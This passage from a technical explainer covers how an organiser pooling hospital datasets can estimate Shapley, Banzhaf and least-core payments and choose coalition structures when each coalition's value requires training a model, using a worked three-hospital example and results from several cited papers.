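| {1,3} | 4 to 10 | 6 to 9 |
| {2,3} | 3 to 9 | 5 to 9 |

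With the tighter limits, party 1's Shapley value lies between 2.5 and 4.83. If the organiser trains a model for {2,3} and finds a value of 8, the range narrows to between 2.83 and 3.83. Measuring {1,2} instead would narrow it by only 0.5. Černý and colleagues choose coalitions to measure in a similar way, but they aim to reduce the total gap between the limits over all coalitions. They use experience from similar games to predict which measurements will help most, and either fix the whole list in advance or choose each coalition after seeing the previous results.

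These limits are valid only if the game is subadditive. In the three-hospital game, they would cap the value of {A,C} at 4 + 3 = 7, but its actual value is 7.5. Information gain has been proved subadditive when the datasets are conditionally independent, but accuracy may not be. The limits can also be far apart. Černý and colleagues cite a proof that no deterministic method can approximate every subadditive game to within a factor much smaller than n if the number of measurements grows only polynomially with n.

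### Sampling the conditions of the core

The least core minimises the largest complaint by solving a linear program with one condition for every coalition. The organiser can train models for a random sample of coalitions and solve the program using only their conditions and the value of the grand coalition. Wang and colleagues extend Yan and Procaccia's guarantee for this method to samples that include predicted values. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed ratio of the largest to the smallest coalition value, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of parties.

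However, the guarantee covers most coalitions, not all. If it allows exceptions for 5% of coalitions, about 51 coalitions in a ten-party collaboration may have larger complaints, and any of them could leave. In the hospital game, suppose the sample contains every coalition except {B}. The program still finds the correct minimum of 1.5 for the largest complaint, but it now allows payments of 2.5 to A, 1 to B and 5 to C, under which B's true complaint would be 3. The organiser should always include the single parties in the sample, which requires only n models.

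Gemp and colleagues also avoid solving a large linear program. One of their methods starts with equal payments and a target for the largest complaint. When a sampled coalition's complaint exceeds the target, the method divides the excess equally among the coalition's members, then adjusts all payments to restore the total.

Equal payments give each hospital 2.83. With a target of 1.5, A and C must receive 6 together but have only 5.67. The method adds 0.17 to each and then subtracts 0.11 from all three, leaving A and C with 2.89 each and B with 2.72. Further steps bring the payments close to the least core's 2.5, 2.5 and 3.5 for A, B and C. The method saves computing time when there are many players, but it doesn't reduce the number of training runs. For ten hospitals, an ordinary computer can solve the full linear program almost immediately.

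### Random variation in training

Even a measured value is uncertain, because training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order in which it processes the records. A number called the seed determines these choices, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can produce models with different scores.

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) valued 20 photographs, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.04 for the Shapley value, so a photograph's rank in one run barely predicted its rank in another. The correlation was 0.86 for the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight.

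A whole hospital usually affects a model much more than a single photograph does, so rankings of hospitals should be more stable. In the three-hospital game, C's Shapley value is 0.75 higher than A's. If each measured coalition value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in this difference also has a standard deviation of 0.5, and A wrongly ranks above C in about 7% of cases. Averaging four runs per coalition reduces this to about 0.1%.

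Wang and Jia explain the Banzhaf value's advantage with a safety margin. They consider two players whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every coalition size. The margin is the smallest error in v that can reverse the players' order, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all coalitions. Among the rules that satisfy Shapley's axioms other than efficiency, the Banzhaf value has the largest margin. With ten players, its margin is 16τ, compared with 5.8τ for the Shapley value. With twenty, the margins are 512τ and 13τ. With three, both are 1.4τ, so switching from the Shapley value to the Banzhaf value would not help the three hospitals.

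The Banzhaf value's advantage also depends on how one measures the errors. Both rules compare players i and j by a weighted average of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}), so both keep the correct order if every coalition's value is off by less than τ/2. The Banzhaf value is safer when large errors fall on a few coalitions, or when independent errors can cancel out.

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. When parties i and j are compared in a ten-party game, the weight for coalitions of five is split among 70 comparisons, one for each set of four others that i or j could join. Sizes one and nine have only one comparison each, v({i}) with v({j}) and the value of everyone except j with the value of everyone except i. Errors in the coalition values therefore tend to cancel out at the middle sizes but not at these two extremes. If all the errors are independent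 and equally large, the four values at the extremes account for 84% of the variance in the difference between the two parties' Shapley values.

The organiser can use this pattern to reduce the noise without changing the payment rule. For ten parties, the important coalitions are the ten single parties and the ten groups of nine. Training each of these 20 coalitions ten times instead of once takes 180 extra runs and halves the standard deviation of the difference, from 0.24 to 0.12 times the error in one run. The Banzhaf value would reach 0.09 without any repeats, but its payments don't generally add up to v(N). For the three hospitals, the Banzhaf payments are 2.625, 2.625 and 3.375, which total 8.625 when only 8.5 is available.

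The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate from a sample. The organiser samples coalitions by including each party with probability one half. A party's estimate is the average value of the sampled coalitions with it minus the average value of those without it. If the sample contained every hospital coalition, including the empty one, equally often, A's estimate would be 6.25 − 3.625 = 2.625. Every trained model contributes to every party's estimate. Wang and Jia prove that, among the rules they consider, only the Banzhaf value can be estimated from such a simple difference of averages.

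A stable ranking may still be a poor one. In Wang and Jia's tests on 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value found mislabelled records better than the Shapley value on eight, equally well on one and less well on four. The Banzhaf value is a reasonable choice for ranking many records when training is noisy, but the case for using it to pay a few organisations is weaker.

### Very large numbers of parties

With thousands of parties, even a small error can be large compared with a party's Shapley value, because these values shrink at the rate log(I)/I as the number of parties I grows. Tamine and colleagues derive this rate by representing each record as a vector and each dataset as the average of its vectors. They define the value of a dataset as a smooth function F of this average.

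Suppose party i has nᵢ records with average μᵢ, and coalition S has n_S records with average μ_S. When i joins, the pooled average moves by

[nᵢ / (n_S + nᵢ)] × (μᵢ − μ_S).

If S contains many parties drawn from a common population, its average is close to the population average μ*. With k members and an average of n̄ records each, it has about kn̄ records. The change in value is therefore approximately

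[nᵢ / (kn̄)] × cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the slope of F at μ* multiplied by the difference μᵢ − μ*. It measures how far party i's data differ from the population in ways that affect the model.

With I parties, the Shapley value gives each coalition size from 0 to I − 1 a weight of 1/I. Adding the contributions for every size except 0 gives the leading term

(nᵢcᵢ / n̄) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I.

The sum in brackets grows like log I, so the leading term shrinks like log(I)/I. Tamine and colleagues prove that the average error of this approximation is at most a constant divided by I. For a party with an average number of records, the leading term falls from 0.052cᵢ with 100 parties to 0.0075cᵢ with 1,000, a factor of about seven.

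The result requires the following assumptions:

- The vectors have limited length, and F has a limited slope that changes smoothly.
- The other parties' datasets are independent draws from one population, and their sizes have an upper limit.
- cᵢ is not zero. Otherwise the value may shrink faster than log(I)/I.

Making F depend only on the average is a strong restriction. Doubling the number of records in a pool while keeping the same proportions leaves its value unchanged, so the result does not cover information gain, which rises with every extra record. The restriction also makes the leading terms average to zero over the population, so some parties have negative values unless cᵢ is zero for everyone.

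An error of 0.001 is 1% of a party's value if that value is 0.1, but 50% if it is 0.002. For this relative error to approach zero, Tamine and colleagues' guarantee requires the number of sampled orders to grow faster than I²/(log I)², where I is the number of parties. For 1,000 parties, this expression is about 21,000. In their simulation with up to 3,500 parties, the error fell faster than the guarantee implied, but the simulation calculated v from a simple formula, without training any models.

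### Finding the best structure

Once the organiser has every coalition's value, it can find the best structure without listing them all. Let f(S) be the value of S in Aumann and Dreze's superadditive cover, which is the largest total its members can reach by dividing themselves up. Either they stay together, or they split into two groups that each divide themselves in the best way:

f(S) = the larger of v(S) and the best f(T) + f(S without T),

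where T can be any non-empty group smaller than S. The calculation starts with single parties and works up to larger coalitions. For the three hospitals, it goes as follows:

| Coalition | Value together | Best total after a split | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 4 | – | 4 |
| {B} | 4 | – | 4 |
| {C} | 3 | – | 3 |
| {A,B} | 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 |
| {A,C} | 7.5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7.5 |
| {B,C} | 7.5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7.5 |
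| {A,B,C} | 8.5 | 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 | 11.5 |

The last row has three splits to compare. Separating A or B gives 11.5, and separating C gives 3 + 8 = 11. Recording the best split at each step gives the structure as well as its total.

The number of steps grows like 3ⁿ, because each party is either in T, in S but not in T, or outside S. 3ⁿ is 59,049 for ten parties and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The number of splits is about half as large, since T and the rest of S describe the same split.

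*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that saves time by splitting only coalitions of certain sizes. With four parties, for example, it only needs to split the group of four and the pairs, because any structure it could reach by splitting a group of three can also be reached by splitting pairs. The search also skips structures that could not beat the best one found so far, even if each coalition had the highest value for its size. Without this skipping, it takes about 1 second for 20 parties and 8 seconds for 22, which is almost no time compared with training a million models.

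### What a guarantee requires

Sandholm and colleagues showed that a search must examine 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures before it can guarantee anything about the best one it has found. That is 512 structures for ten parties and 524,288 for twenty. Their only assumption about v is that no coalition has a negative value. The structures to examine are the grand coalition and every division into two groups, which together contain every coalition at least once.

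A coalition that a search misses could be worth more than all the others combined, so the search must cover every coalition before it can guarantee any share of the highest possible total. With n parties, examining the 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures that contain one or two coalitions is enough. The best of these has at least 1/n of the highest possible total, because the optimal structure has at most n coalitions and none of them is worth more than the best structure examined. Also examining the structure in which every party works alone raises the guarantee to 2/n.

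In machine learning, this is mainly a negative result. Examining 512 structures for ten parties instead of all 115,975 still requires training all 1,023 models, and once the organiser has those, the recursion quickly gives the exact answer.

Knowing more about v can make most of this work unnecessary. If v is monotone, no coalition is worth more than the grand coalition, so the grand coalition is worth at least 1/n of the highest total. The organiser then needs to train only one model to get the same guarantee. If v is superadditive or subadditive, the organiser knows a best structure without training any models.

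### Searching without every value

Lee and colleagues avoid calculating most coalition values by choosing the coalition structure and the coalitions' plans in one integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program assigns each player to a coalition and chooses items for each coalition within its pooled budget. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which gives an upper limit on the total value. If the limit for a set of structures is no higher than the best solution so far, the solver discards the whole set without valuing each coalition separately.

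Lee and colleagues also require that no part of a group would gain by breaking away. They add these conditions only when a proposed solution violates them. On randomly generated examples with up to 16 players, the method found a stable structure with the highest total and proved it was the best. With 30 players, it came within 1% of the upper limit in an hour while calculating 766 of about a billion coalition values. An exhaustive search for a stable structure would have taken an estimated 25 years or more. They tested only one example for each combination of player number and pooling rule, so other games may be harder.

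The method needs a mathematical description of how a coalition produces its value. It could be useful for laboratories that pool machine hours, where v is the value of the best plan the machines can carry out. It doesn't apply directly to hospitals that pool data, because no short list of equations can replace the training run that determines v(AC).

For trained models, a simple alternative is to start with all parties separate and repeatedly merge the two coalitions that gain the most by joining. Lee and colleagues use a similar procedure, with added stability checks, to give their solver a good starting point. In the hospital game, the simple procedure stops at one of the two best structures.

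Without the stability checks, this needs at most n + (n − 1)² models, which is 91 for ten parties and 381 for twenty. It can miss a group whose members gain only when three or more join at once. Under Sandholm and colleagues' result, it cannot guarantee the quality of the grouping it finds unless the organiser knows more about v.

### A procedure by number of parties

The best approach depends on the number of parties and the cost of a training run. If each run takes about an hour and the organiser has several machines, a reasonable plan is:

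| Parties | Coalition values | Coalition structure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Train every coalition | Use the recursion |
| About 11 to 20 | Train the single parties, the grand coalition and the groups missing one party, then sample joining orders and predict the rest | Use the recursion on the estimates, then train any untested coalitions in the leading structures |
| About 21 to a few hundred | Sample joining orders | Merge step by step, considering only groups that could legally form |
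| Thousands | Sample each coalition size separately, and compare with the leading term if its assumptions hold | Compare a short list of proposed groupings |

These limits depend on how long training takes. A single machine can value every coalition of twenty parties in 12 days if each model is a small regression that trains in one second. If a large model takes a week to train, even the 31 coalitions of five parties may be too many.

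The decisions to check with new seeds are those with the smallest margins. Suppose again that each measured hospital value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A and C gain only 0.5 by merging, so if each of the three models involved is run once, the merger would appear to be a loss about 28% of the time. Reducing this to about 2% takes 12 runs of each model. Merging A and B loses 3, which is so much larger than the noise that one run of each model is almost always enough.

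The organiser should also retrain the coalitions in the winning structure and its closest rivals. The structure with the highest estimated total has often benefited from lucky runs, so its first estimate is likely to be too high. The final comparison should use only the new runs, because including the old ones would bring back some of that bias.

Repeating the training with new seeds does not reveal errors that all the runs share. If every model is tested on the same 500 patients, an unusual sample can favour one hospital in every run. The organiser can check for this by scoring the existing models on a second set of patients, which requires no further training.
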